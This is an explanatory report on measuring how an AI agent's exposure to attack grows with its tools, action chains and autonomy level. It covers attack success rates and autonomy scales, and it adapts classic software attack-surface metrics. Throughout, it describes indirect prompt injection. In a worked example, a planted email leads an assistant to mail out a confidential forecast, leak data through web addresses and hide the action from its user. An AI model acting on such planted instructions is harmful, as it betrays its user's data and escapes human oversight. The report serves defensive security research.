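# Measuring how an AI agent's attack surface grows with its autonomy and tool access

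## How an agent can be attacked, and what there is to measure

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, having software carry it out, and reading the result. People use agents to answer email, write code, browse the web and make purchases. Agents act with their users' permissions and read material that strangers can write, so an attacker who controls some of that material may be able to steer what an agent does. An agent's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can get data into it, get data out of it, or make it act. It is not clear how far measurements support the natural expectation that attacks succeed more often as an agent gets more tools, takes more steps and asks for human approval less often. This is partly because people use words such as "risk" and "attack surface" for several different quantities.

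### The agent loop

There is no settled definition of an agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent's operation as a loop of four steps: plan, select a tool, execute it and update state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. The update matters most for security because it adds the tool's result to the same text that holds the user's request and the developer's instructions. The model uses this text, called its context, to decide what to do next.

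Suppose an email assistant has five tools, which let it read mail, read files, search the web, edit a calendar and send mail. Its user asks which messages about the second-quarter budget need an answer. The assistant fetches ten messages, opens a spreadsheet that one of them mentions, looks for a free hour on the calendar and writes a summary. This sequence of tool calls is an action chain. If the assistant has to ask the user before it sends anything, that request is an approval step. An agent's autonomy level ranks how much it does without human direction, and partly depends on the number of approval steps.

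Developers often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and donated to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes hosts (the applications that contain the language model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (services that supply context and tools). The email assistant's host might connect to one server for mail and another for the calendar, run by different companies. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), makes the host process responsible for enforcing security boundaries. The protocol therefore does not protect an agent by itself, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise emphasizes how carefully developers implement the controls.

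### From a planted message to a harmful tool call

An indirect prompt injection places instructions in material the agent reads while working for its user, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types the instructions into the system as its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" and traces it to an old weakness in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, notes that one text planted on a public webpage can compromise any agent that processes the page, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

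Suppose an attacker sends the email assistant's user a message that looks like ordinary correspondence about the budget but also tells the assistant to find the profit forecast in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. Nothing happens until the user asks about the budget. The assistant then fetches the message along with nine genuine ones, and the planted instruction enters the context. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, the assistant looks up the forecast, calls the send tool with the attacker's address and returns a normal-looking summary to the user.

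The attack can fail at several points. For example, the assistant may never read the message. Many experiments skip this step by giving the planted text directly to the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that natural queries over 11 standard document collections never retrieved ordinary planted text, but nearly always retrieved planted text optimised for retrieval.

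The model may also read the instruction and ignore it, as developers train it to do, or the agent may lack the tool that the attack needs. An assistant that cannot send mail cannot mail out a forecast, but it may still be able to leak the forecast in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum describes attacks in which an agent leaks data by opening a web address that contains it.

Finally, a person or an automated filter may block the action. A user can do so only if there is some sign that something is wrong, and attackers can try to remove the signs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks counted only if they triggered the harmful action and left no trace of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent mail marks a message about a contract deadline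 as read and leaves it out of the summary.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured how many attacks failed at each stage. They built a simulated email assistant with a send tool and invited the public to attack it by email. At the top level of the contest, the user asked about a second-quarter budget and the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another message, much as in the example above. The main phase drew about 371,000 submissions.

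| Stage reached | Submissions | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Reached the model | 362,000 | 98% |
| Escaped detection | 180,000 | 50% |
| Triggered the send tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Had the right destination | 6,100 | 85% |
| Had the right content too | 3,000 | 49% |

Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded end to end. The 98% in the second row is artificially high because two of the four levels always placed the attacker's message in the context.

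It is tempting to treat the stages as independent hurdles and multiply their pass rates. The contest data show why that goes wrong. Among the 183,000 submissions that the defences detected, 34,000 triggered the send tool, or 19%, against 4% of the undetected ones. Wording forceful enough to move the model was also easier to spot. Someone who multiplied the overall rate of tool calls by the overall rate of escaping detection would expect about 20,000 undetected tool calls, nearly three times the real number. The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

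P(success) = P(read) × P(undetected, given read) × P(correct tool call, given read and undetected)

For a deployment with approval steps, the product gains one more factor, the probability that the human lets the call through.

### Four quantities

Four things can change when someone alters the email assistant, and discussions of agent security often run them together.

The simplest way to measure an attack surface is to count its entry points and exit points. An entry point is any place where text an attacker can influence reaches the agent, including tool results and tool descriptions. An exit point is any tool the agent can use to send data out or change something in the world. The email assistant has at least four entry points (incoming mail, shared files, webpages and calendar invitations) and at least two exit points (sending mail and editing the calendar). Formal attack surface metrics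 refine this count.

Exploitability is how likely an attack is to succeed against a given deployment. Damage potential is the worst an attacker could do with the permissions the agent holds. Expected loss combines likelihood and harm over a period:

expected loss = number of attack attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

The average damage per successful attack is usually well below the damage potential, because most attackers will not achieve the worst case. The number of attempts depends on the attackers and on how attractive and reachable the target is, so testing the agent alone cannot determine it.

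These quantities can move separately:

| Change to the email assistant | Attack surface | Exploitability | Damage potential | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second search engine covering the same pages | up | flat | flat | flat |
| Extend file access from one private folder to the whole private drive | flat | flat | up | up |
| Replace the model with one that resists planted instructions better | flat | down | flat | down |
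| Publish the user's address where many more attackers will find it | flat | flat | flat | up |

The file-access case follows an example in the Frontier Model Forum brief, where the same injection does little to a tightly restricted agent but leads to data theft when the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Anthropic measured the effect of changing the model by running an automated attacker against two of its models in the same 40 coding scenarios, both with extended reasoning on. The attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Claude Opus 5. Exploitability fell more than twelvefold while the tools and permissions stayed the same.

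Other changes affect every measure at once. For example, giving a send tool to an assistant that could previously only read adds an exit point, makes a new class of attack possible and makes the worst case much worse. The effect depends on what the assistant already had. Practitioners call the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta", and counting tools does not show whether a new one completes it.

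Exploitability and damage also vary between attacks on a single agent. CAISI tested five malicious tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but this average weights the harmless email and the ransom equally. The script attack succeeded often and had severe consequences. Theft of large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do far more harm than the email.

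### Attack success rate and its units

Researchers usually measure exploitability by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. They need to define what counts as an attempt and what counts as success.

The numerator depends on what counts as success. The scoring instructions in *Divide and Inject* (2026) require the agent to act on the planted content, not just read it. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it evaded detection and the agent called the right tool with the right recipient and content. Their number of successes would have more than doubled if they had counted every undetected call to the send tool.

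The denominator makes a larger difference. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The ASR can be correctly reported as 3.2% of attempts, 12.8% of submissions, or 100% of models, since participants broke every model at least once.

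Papers commonly report attack success rate (ASR) in three ways. ASR per attempt is the share of individual tries that succeed. ASR per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one attack worked. ASR within N tries is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in N tries. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, ASR within N tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows, even when p is small.

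Real attacks do not follow that formula closely. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios. With p at 0.56%, the formula predicts at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13. Successes clustered in a minority of weak scenarios. Models can also rank differently depending on whether success is measured per attempt or per scenario. With Anthropic's detection probes switched on, Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower ASR per attempt than Claude Opus 5 (0.09% against 0.18%), but the attacker succeeded against it in five scenarios, compared with four for Opus 5. With a difference of only one scenario, neither model is clearly safer on these results.

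Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can repeat them. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. VentureBeat reported a larger increase from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Without safeguards, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The same model resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, so the success rate in one kind of deployment may be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

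In competitions, the ASR also depends on where participants choose to spend their effort. A team that fails 500 times and then succeeds lowers the ASR, even though it has shown that a persistent attacker can get in. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also reported what share of the teams that attempted a configuration eventually solved it. At the top level of their contest, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, that share was 60% against a text classifier and 17% against all the defences together. They also counted the failed submissions before a team's first success, which averaged 89 against the text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge.

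None of these rates is the probability that a real agent will be breached. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same caution about OpenAI's figures of roughly 3% to 4% for indirect attacks on its GPT-5.6 models. Test conditions often favour the attacker. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. A stranger emailing the assistant would rarely have that information. But participants had only one turn, so they couldn't follow up on the agent's response.

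### Three claims about exploitability

The expectation that risk grows with autonomy and tool access comes down to three claims, each of which could be false.

- More tools raise exploitability. Each tool may bring in untrusted text or supply the action that an attack needs. It may equally add only to the damage potential, or duplicate an entry point that the attacker already has.
- Longer action chains raise exploitability. An assistant that reads forty messages has more chances to meet a planted one than an assistant that reads two. An attack that needs many correct steps also has more places to break down.
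- Fewer approval steps raise exploitability. Every step that a developer removes is one less point at which a human can stop a harmful call. The loss is small, however, if the human was approving every request without reading it.

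## Scales of agent autonomy and what they leave out

An autonomy level reduces much of an agent's deployment to a single rank. If exploitability rose steadily with that rank, a regulator could set security rules by level, and a researcher could plot attack success against it. Several groups have proposed such scales for language-model agents since 2025, but the scales rank different things. The groups argue that risk rises with the level, but they do not measure attack success at each level.

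### What the main scales rank

Autonomy scales come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later assigned separate levels of automation to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The best-known scale today, from the engineering standards body SAE, covers automated driving and runs from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the car needs no driver.

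*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. The person or group an agent acts for, called the principal, takes the driver's place. At level A.3, the agent performs most tasks itself but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.5 it works without oversight.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels correspond to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do and where it operates. To show this, it describes one research agent at all five levels with the same model, tools, environment and request.

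The Hugging Face paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) ranks agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At successive levels, the output determines which branch runs, then which tools are called and with what inputs, then whether the program continues and with which step. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous" agent writes and runs new code.

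*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that mixes autonomy with capability. The scale begins with scripted chatbots, then adds memory, planning, tool use and the ability to revise one's own strategies, and ends with an agent that has lasting goals and shares human values.

A number on one scale doesn't carry over to another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to Feng's level 2. The labels also conflict, because Feng names levels after the user's role and Su and colleagues name them after the agent's. Feng's level 2 is "collaborator" and level 3 is "consultant", while Su and colleagues use the same words in the opposite order.

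### Security claims without measurements

Feng and colleagues state that the number of possible attack surfaces increases with autonomy. They cite a study of attacks on commercial agents but do not test the claim themselves. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own example, in which the tools and environment stay the same at every level, so the agent's entry and exit points do too. More autonomy could still change how often the agent uses those points unsupervised and which passwords the user has given it. Feng and colleagues mention stored credentials as a particular concern at level 4.

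Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them by the values at stake, and considered how rising autonomy affects each value. They conclude that security risk increases, but their argument mostly concerns the last step on the scale. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open routes that no developer foresaw. But the email assistant from the previous section belongs at the fourth level, and an attacker can steal the profit forecast using only its ordinary send tool.

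Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate greater autonomy with weaker and less frequent oversight. They tie risk more directly to efficacy, a separate property that combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They describe their efficacy ratings as heuristics.

The survey by Su and colleagues looks the most quantitative, but its risk ratings are judgements based on the literature. One table, with the stated aim of quantifying how threats evolve, rates risk as low, medium or high on eight attack surfaces. Its columns are traditional AI, language models on their own, and agents, rather than the five autonomy levels. Agents rate "high" in all eight rows, so the table cannot show whether one kind of agent is riskier than another. A second table lists the level at which each dangerous capability first appears and puts tool use at level 3. However,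 the survey's examples at level 2 include voice assistants that manage calendars, which already requires something very like a tool.

These arguments that exploitability rises with autonomy may well be right, but they include no estimate of how fast it rises or whether it rises at every step.

### The email assistant at five levels

Placing the email assistant on Feng's scale shows what changes between levels. It keeps the same five tools in every row below.

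| Level and user's role | What the assistant does with the budget messages | Where the user could stop the forecast leaving |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Summarises a message or drafts a reply when asked | Before any action |
| L2, collaborator | Reads and drafts while the user checks figures in a shared document | By taking over at any point, or at sign-off |
| L3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking which messages matter and what tone to use | When consulted, or at sign-off |
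| L4, approver | Works through the mailbox alone and asks before consequential actions | At sign-off only |
| L5, observer | Answers the mail itself and keeps a log | Only by using the emergency off switch in time |

The steps between levels are uneven. In the framework, users approve consequential actions at L4, and Feng and colleagues note that agents at lower levels seek the same approval as well as further input. Moving from L1 to L4 therefore removes many chances to notice a problem but keeps this final approval, which L5 removes. As a result, attack success might stay fairly flat from L1 to L4 and then jump at L5.

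This depends on the assistant recognising that a send is consequential. The user can list conditions in advance, such as any message to a new address. The assistant has to judge anything not on the list, and the paper describes reliable judgement of this kind as an open problem. If the assistant treats the forecast email as routine, an L4 deployment behaves like L5 for that call.

The same changes affect the assistant's rating differently on the other scales. On the Hugging Face scale, it is a multi-step agent whether or not the user has to approve each send or any other action, because the model chooses the next step either way. Giving the assistant a tool that runs code it has written might move it to the top level, even if a person had to approve every script.

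### The same level with different exposure

The larger problem with these scales is that two agents at the same level can differ in every other respect. For example, a company might run two L4 agents, one to book meeting rooms and the other as the email assistant.

| | Room-booking agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Feng level | L4 | L4 |
| Asks the user before | Cancelling another person's booking | Sending to a new address |
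| Tools | Read and edit one office calendar | Mail, files, web search, calendar, sending |
| Who can write what it reads | Employees | Anyone |
| Private data within reach | Room bookings | The mailbox and shared files |
| Channel to the outside | None | Email and web requests |
| Worst plausible result | Lost bookings | Theft of confidential files |

The email assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the room-booking agent has at most one. A rule that sets security requirements by autonomy level would treat them alike.

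Staufer and colleagues document a similar contrast between real products. They place Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, at L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, which automates business tasks, reaches L5 when changes in a company's data trigger it. Comet reads pages that anyone can publish, and security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in it in 2025. Breeze works mainly with internal databases and company tools, which limits its effect on the outside world. It may still read hostile text if customers can add text to those databases, but attackers have fewer ways to reach it than they have with Comet.

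Feng and colleagues accept this separation. They distinguish autonomy from "agency", which in their usage depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. Their autonomy level was never meant to capture tool access, so it is not a measure of total exposure.

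An agent with a low autonomy level can also have a serious weakness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run shell commands and manage files, and places them at only L2 on a six-level scale by Mirsky, which starts at L0. They fall short of L3 because they cannot reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence and hand control to a person. They are therefore rated low because they lack a safeguard, and their tools would still let an attacker do a great deal.

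### Whether two raters would agree

An autonomy scale should give similar results when different people apply it, but many products don't have a single level. Staufer and colleagues rate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, L1 to L4 because it can plan without acting in one mode and take many steps without approval in another. ChatGPT Agent spans L2 to L4. Two raters could easily agree on such a range and still disagree about the level at which a particular customer runs the product.

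Agreement varies widely across studies of related judgements. Their statistics, kappa and alpha, equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

- Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI. Two researchers sorted a sample of the answers into five levels, using fixed rules that looked for signs such as a required approval or an optional veto. Their kappa was 0.94. This form of kappa penalises near misses only lightly, and about 8% of all the answers fell between two levels.
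- Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, had 52 AI experts judge how much human involvement agents would need in 844 work tasks. Alpha was 0.511 on a five-level scale.
- *DelegationBench* (2026) asked three people whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. Alpha was 0.437, and 0.543 when the only choice was between acting and not acting.

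These studies are indirect evidence because none of them had people rate configured agents. They suggest that raters can agree when they have explicit rules and are looking for a stated approval requirement. Agreement is weaker when raters must judge how much human involvement a task needs. Feng's L4 involves both kinds of judgement. A rater can easily check whether a configuration file requires approval for the send tool, but cannot easily check whether the file covers every consequential action.

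Feng and colleagues propose using an "assisted evaluation" to set an agent's autonomy level by observation rather than opinion. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a standby user gives simple approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. Its level is based on the least user involvement it needed to pass.

This would make ratings more repeatable, but it would also partly measure capability. A better model needs less help and would receive a higher level, even with the same approval settings. Raising the success threshold could lower the level of an unchanged agent. The paper defines autonomy as a design choice independent of capability, so the test conflicts with its own definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions and metrics, similarly note that the nine benchmarks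 combined in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measure specific capabilities, not the components of broader properties such as autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) derives autonomy from recorded runs, as a function of task complexity. This is useful for deciding what to delegate, but it does not measure how many of an attacker's actions a person would have had the chance to block.

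### One level or several dimensions

The main argument for a single level of autonomy is that people will use it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for governing agents at ExxonMobil, where lawyers and risk managers review systems alongside engineers. They argue that reviewers will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, so they use five levels of allowed autonomy. A separate five-level rating of what the agent can do sets the maximum, and the company chooses a level up to that maximum based on the possible impact, whether actions can be undone and who is accountable. Choudhuri and colleagues also chose a single scale over Parasuraman's separate stages, because it let them compare very different tasks.

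Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, each giving a single maximum level of autonomy for a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, issue the certificate. Other developers could consult it before connecting their own agents. Adding a tool that can change a database could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

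The certificate applies only to a listed configuration, so a reader would need the list as well as the level to judge the risk. The tests would also have to include attacks. Planted text cannot bypass an approval step that ordinary software enforces, but if the model decides when to request approval, planted text may cause it to treat a harmful action as routine. An agent certified at L4 would then take that action without approval, as it would at L5.

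The main argument for several dimensions is that a single rank can hide the combinations that cause harm. An evaluator could instead rate five things separately:

- how long the agent's tasks last
- how broad its range of actions is
- how open its environment is
- how much authority people have delegated to it
- whether it can create subagents, which are further agents that work for it

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) illustrates why combinations of permissions matter with a small model worked out by hand. In the model, five agents run computing infrastructure, and the authorities have ordered one workload to stop. An emergency package then grants four extra permissions. No single permission allows the agents to restart the workload, but two of the six possible pairs do, as does every set of three. Someone who scored each permission separately could therefore miss the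 problem. The model contains no real AI agents, so it doesn't measure how often such combinations occur.

The dimensions are hard to separate cleanly. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses one scale for human oversight and another for operational reach, and assigns reversibility to the second. An approval step determines who authorises a deletion, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can recover the file. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also defines autonomy separately from permission to act. However, its highest autonomy level is the power to delegate authority to subordinate agents, so the autonomy scale still includes the creation of subagents.

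Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile each agent by rating its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. Their efficacy rating distinguishes between simulated environments, environments the agent affects only through human intermediaries, and physical environments. This leaves a gap for software agents, because an assistant that sends an email or deletes a file fits none of these categories well.

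Profiles are also hard to compare. Five dimensions with only three settings each give 243 combinations. If one agent has more tools and another has fewer approval steps, their profiles do not show which is more exposed. To rank them, someone has to choose a weight for each dimension, as the designers of risk-scoring formulas do.

For measuring attack surface, the case for separate dimensions is stronger than the case for a single autonomy level. A single level is still a reasonable shorthand for how a deployment handles approval, if it comes with a list of tools and permissions.

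### What an experiment can vary

Several parts of autonomy are settings that a developer can change while keeping the same model, user tasks and attacks.

| Part of autonomy | How to vary it in the email assistant | What could confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval steps | Require approval for every call, for sends only, or for none | How carefully the approver reads |
| Task duration | Cap the number of tool calls | Longer runs may also read more untrusted text |
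| Breadth of actions | Add or remove tools | A tool may add an entry point, an exit point or both |
| Openness of environment | Accept mail from colleagues only, or from anyone | The attacker's access changes too |
| Delegated authority | Widen file access or raise a spending limit | Damage may change while the success rate stays the same |
| Creation of subagents | Allow or forbid them | Subagents may bring extra steps and permissions |

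Moving an agent up a level usually changes several rows at once. An assistant that no longer consults its user will probably also run longer between interruptions. If attacks then succeed more often, the experimenter cannot tell which change was responsible.

Other parts of the published scales are properties of the model, such as an ability to recognise its own limits, or the shared human values at the top of the scale by Su and colleagues. Developers cannot switch these on without changing the rest of the model. Replacing the model also changes the agent's resistance to planted instructions, as Anthropic's coding test showed. An experiment on autonomy therefore has to keep the model fixed or repeat every condition with each model. To test whether the settings reinforce one another, it also has to run each approval rule with each set of tools.

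## What theory predicts about growth

In the 2000s, computer scientists devised ways to measure the attack surfaces of operating systems and servers. Their metrics predict that a system gains opportunities for attack whenever it gains features. The same prediction applies to agents, but it concerns how many attacks are possible, not how often they succeed. Simple probability and counting give more specific predictions. Risk may grow with each hostile text an agent reads, multiply as tools combine, or jump when an agent gains the last ability an attack requires.

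### Counting attack opportunities in Windows

Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 features of Windows that attackers often used, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone could change. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more and scored a running copy of Windows by counting each feature, multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results. An open socket adds 1.0 to the score. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as an administrator.

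Windows NT 4.0 with its optional web server scored 598.3, and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist, which turns off services and removes unneeded accounts. The same checklist cut the Windows 2000 score from 342.2 to 305.1. These results fit experience, since the Code Red worm did not affect systems locked down this way. But Howard had used the history of attacks on Windows to choose the features and weights, so some agreement with that history was likely.

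Howard and colleagues warned against reading much into the total. It mixes units by counting sockets and guest accounts together, and two systems with opposite weaknesses can get the same score. They also advised against comparing different systems, such as Windows and Linux. For agents, a bigger problem is that the sum leaves out interactions, so a socket counts the same whether the service behind it runs as an administrator or as an ordinary user.

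### Manadhata and Wing's metric

Howard's method depends on an expert who knows how attackers have treated a particular system. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing wanted a method that would work on any program, so they defined the attack surface by how data moves. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, include the following:

- **Entry points and exit points** are methods, meaning functions in the program's code, that receive data from outside or send it out. A method counts as indirect if the data passes through another method on the way.
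- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- **Untrusted data items** are lasting items, such as files, through which an attacker can pass data to the system or get data from it.

Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first acquire. In the mail-server measurements, root (full administrator) privilege counted as 5. Effort counted as 1 for a method that anyone could call and 3 for one that required a login. A method running as root therefore contributed 5 if anyone could call it and 5/3 if it required a login.

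The attack surface is a triple of sums, with one total for each kind of resource:

attack surface = (Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items)

The researchers measured two mail servers that use the IMAP protocol and two file-transfer (FTP) servers.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (IMAP) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
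| Cyrus (IMAP) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (FTP) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (FTP) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Recalculating from the paper's counts and weights gives about 474 for Courier's methods and 322 for ProFTPD's, but neither correction changes a ranking. Cyrus has the smaller attack surface for methods and data, while Courier has the smaller one for channels, so someone choosing between them has to decide which kind of exposure matters most.

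The choice of weights can also determine which system scores higher. The two FTP servers have almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 and 109. When the researchers spaced the privilege values 2 apart and the access values 17 apart, Wu-FTPD had the larger methods score, 444.6 against 349.7. With spacings of 17 and 6, ProFTPD had the larger score, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. Courier, which had many more entry and exit points than Cyrus, scored higher under almost any weights.

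*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) compared three versions of one business application. Between the first and second versions, the number of entry and exit points rose 6%, from 63 to 67, but the attack surface score rose less than 1%, from 4,649 to 4,687. In the third version, the number of points rose 12%, to 75, and the score rose 13%, to 5,298, even though the developers had also moved one public interface inside the platform. An internal method counted for one-eighteenth as much as the same method open to the public. So even in ordinary software, the number of entry and exit points is a poor guide to how much the weighted attack surface has grown.

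### Evidence for the metric

Manadhata and Wing's group surveyed 20 experienced system administrators to test the metric's components. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels belonged in the measure, 85% agreed that data items did, and 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. The responses were inconclusive on whether a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates damage.

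The researchers also extracted 202 observations from 110 Microsoft Security Bulletins, which are public notices about vulnerabilities. Microsoft's severity ratings tended to be higher when the vulnerable method had more privilege, and lower when an attacker needed more access rights to reach it. This supports including privilege and access rights in the measure. However, Microsoft bases its ratings on impact and difficulty of exploitation, so the test compares one expert judgement with another. Manadhata and colleagues left to future work the question of whether systems with larger scores suffer more attacks.

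They also stressed that a system with a large attack surface does not necessarily have many vulnerabilities. A larger measurement means that attackers can probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage. The Sasser worm, for example, exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows Server 2003 restricted that interface to local administrators, so the worm did not affect it.

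*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) contains the strongest theoretical result. It proves that, everything else being equal, a system with all the resources of another and at least one more has a strictly larger set of potential attacks. The result has a similar limit, because it counts any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or sends out data as a potential attack, whether or not it does harm. The theorem therefore predicts more opportunities for attack, but not a higher success rate.

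The same paper compares the metric to a standard risk calculation, which multiplies the probability of each event by its consequence and adds the results. Because vulnerabilities are hard to predict, the researchers assumed that every method has a vulnerability and set every probability to 1. This is cautious when comparing versions of a server, but it ignores how exploitable each method is.

Adding up scores also produces odd results when one item is far more dangerous than the rest. A system with 1,000 entry points scored 1 each gets a higher total than one with a single entry point scored 999, although the first is intuitively safer. Manadhata and colleagues did not expect such cases among similar systems. Such cases seem more likely among agents, where one may have dozens of harmless lookup tools and another a single tool that runs any command.

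### Applying the metric to an agent

Each term in the metric has a counterpart in an agent, but none of them matches perfectly.

| Term | Counterpart in the email assistant | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A tool whose results or description a stranger can influence | Planted text can affect every later call, whichever tool fetched it |
| Exit point | A tool that sends data or changes something | A tool meant for reading webpages can leak data in the address it requests |
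| Channel | The mail account, the web connection, a link to an MCP server | An attacker can leave text where the agent will find it, without ever connecting to the agent |
| Untrusted data item | Shared files, calendar entries, saved memories | Plain text can carry instructions, so the file type reveals little |
| Damage potential | The permissions behind each tool | Damage often depends on using several tools together |
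| Effort | What it takes to put text in front of the agent | The attacker uses the agent's access rights and needn't acquire them |

Data flow causes the most trouble because everything an agent reads shares one context. In a conventional program, the code determines which methods can pass data to one another, and an analyst can in principle trace the links. An agent has no such fixed links, so a calendar invitation can influence an email even if no programmer connected the two. Under the metric's definition, almost every tool becomes an indirect entry point as soon as one tool reads hostile text.

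Privilege may also fail to distinguish the assistant's tools, because they all act for the same user. The researchers had this problem with SAP's software, where all the code ran with the same privilege, so they rated damage by the source of each method's input instead. For an agent, an evaluator could rate each tool by what it can do, though that again requires expert judgement.

The theorem's condition of "everything else being equal" is also harder to satisfy for agents. Adding a function to a server usually leaves the old functions working as before, but a new tool's description enters the agent's context and may change how the model uses its other tools. The set of possible attacks grows, but the success rate of a particular attack could rise or fall.

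Finally, the metric doesn't measure how well the model resists planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 had the same tools in Anthropic's coding test and would get the same score, even though their attack success rates per attempt differed twelvefold.

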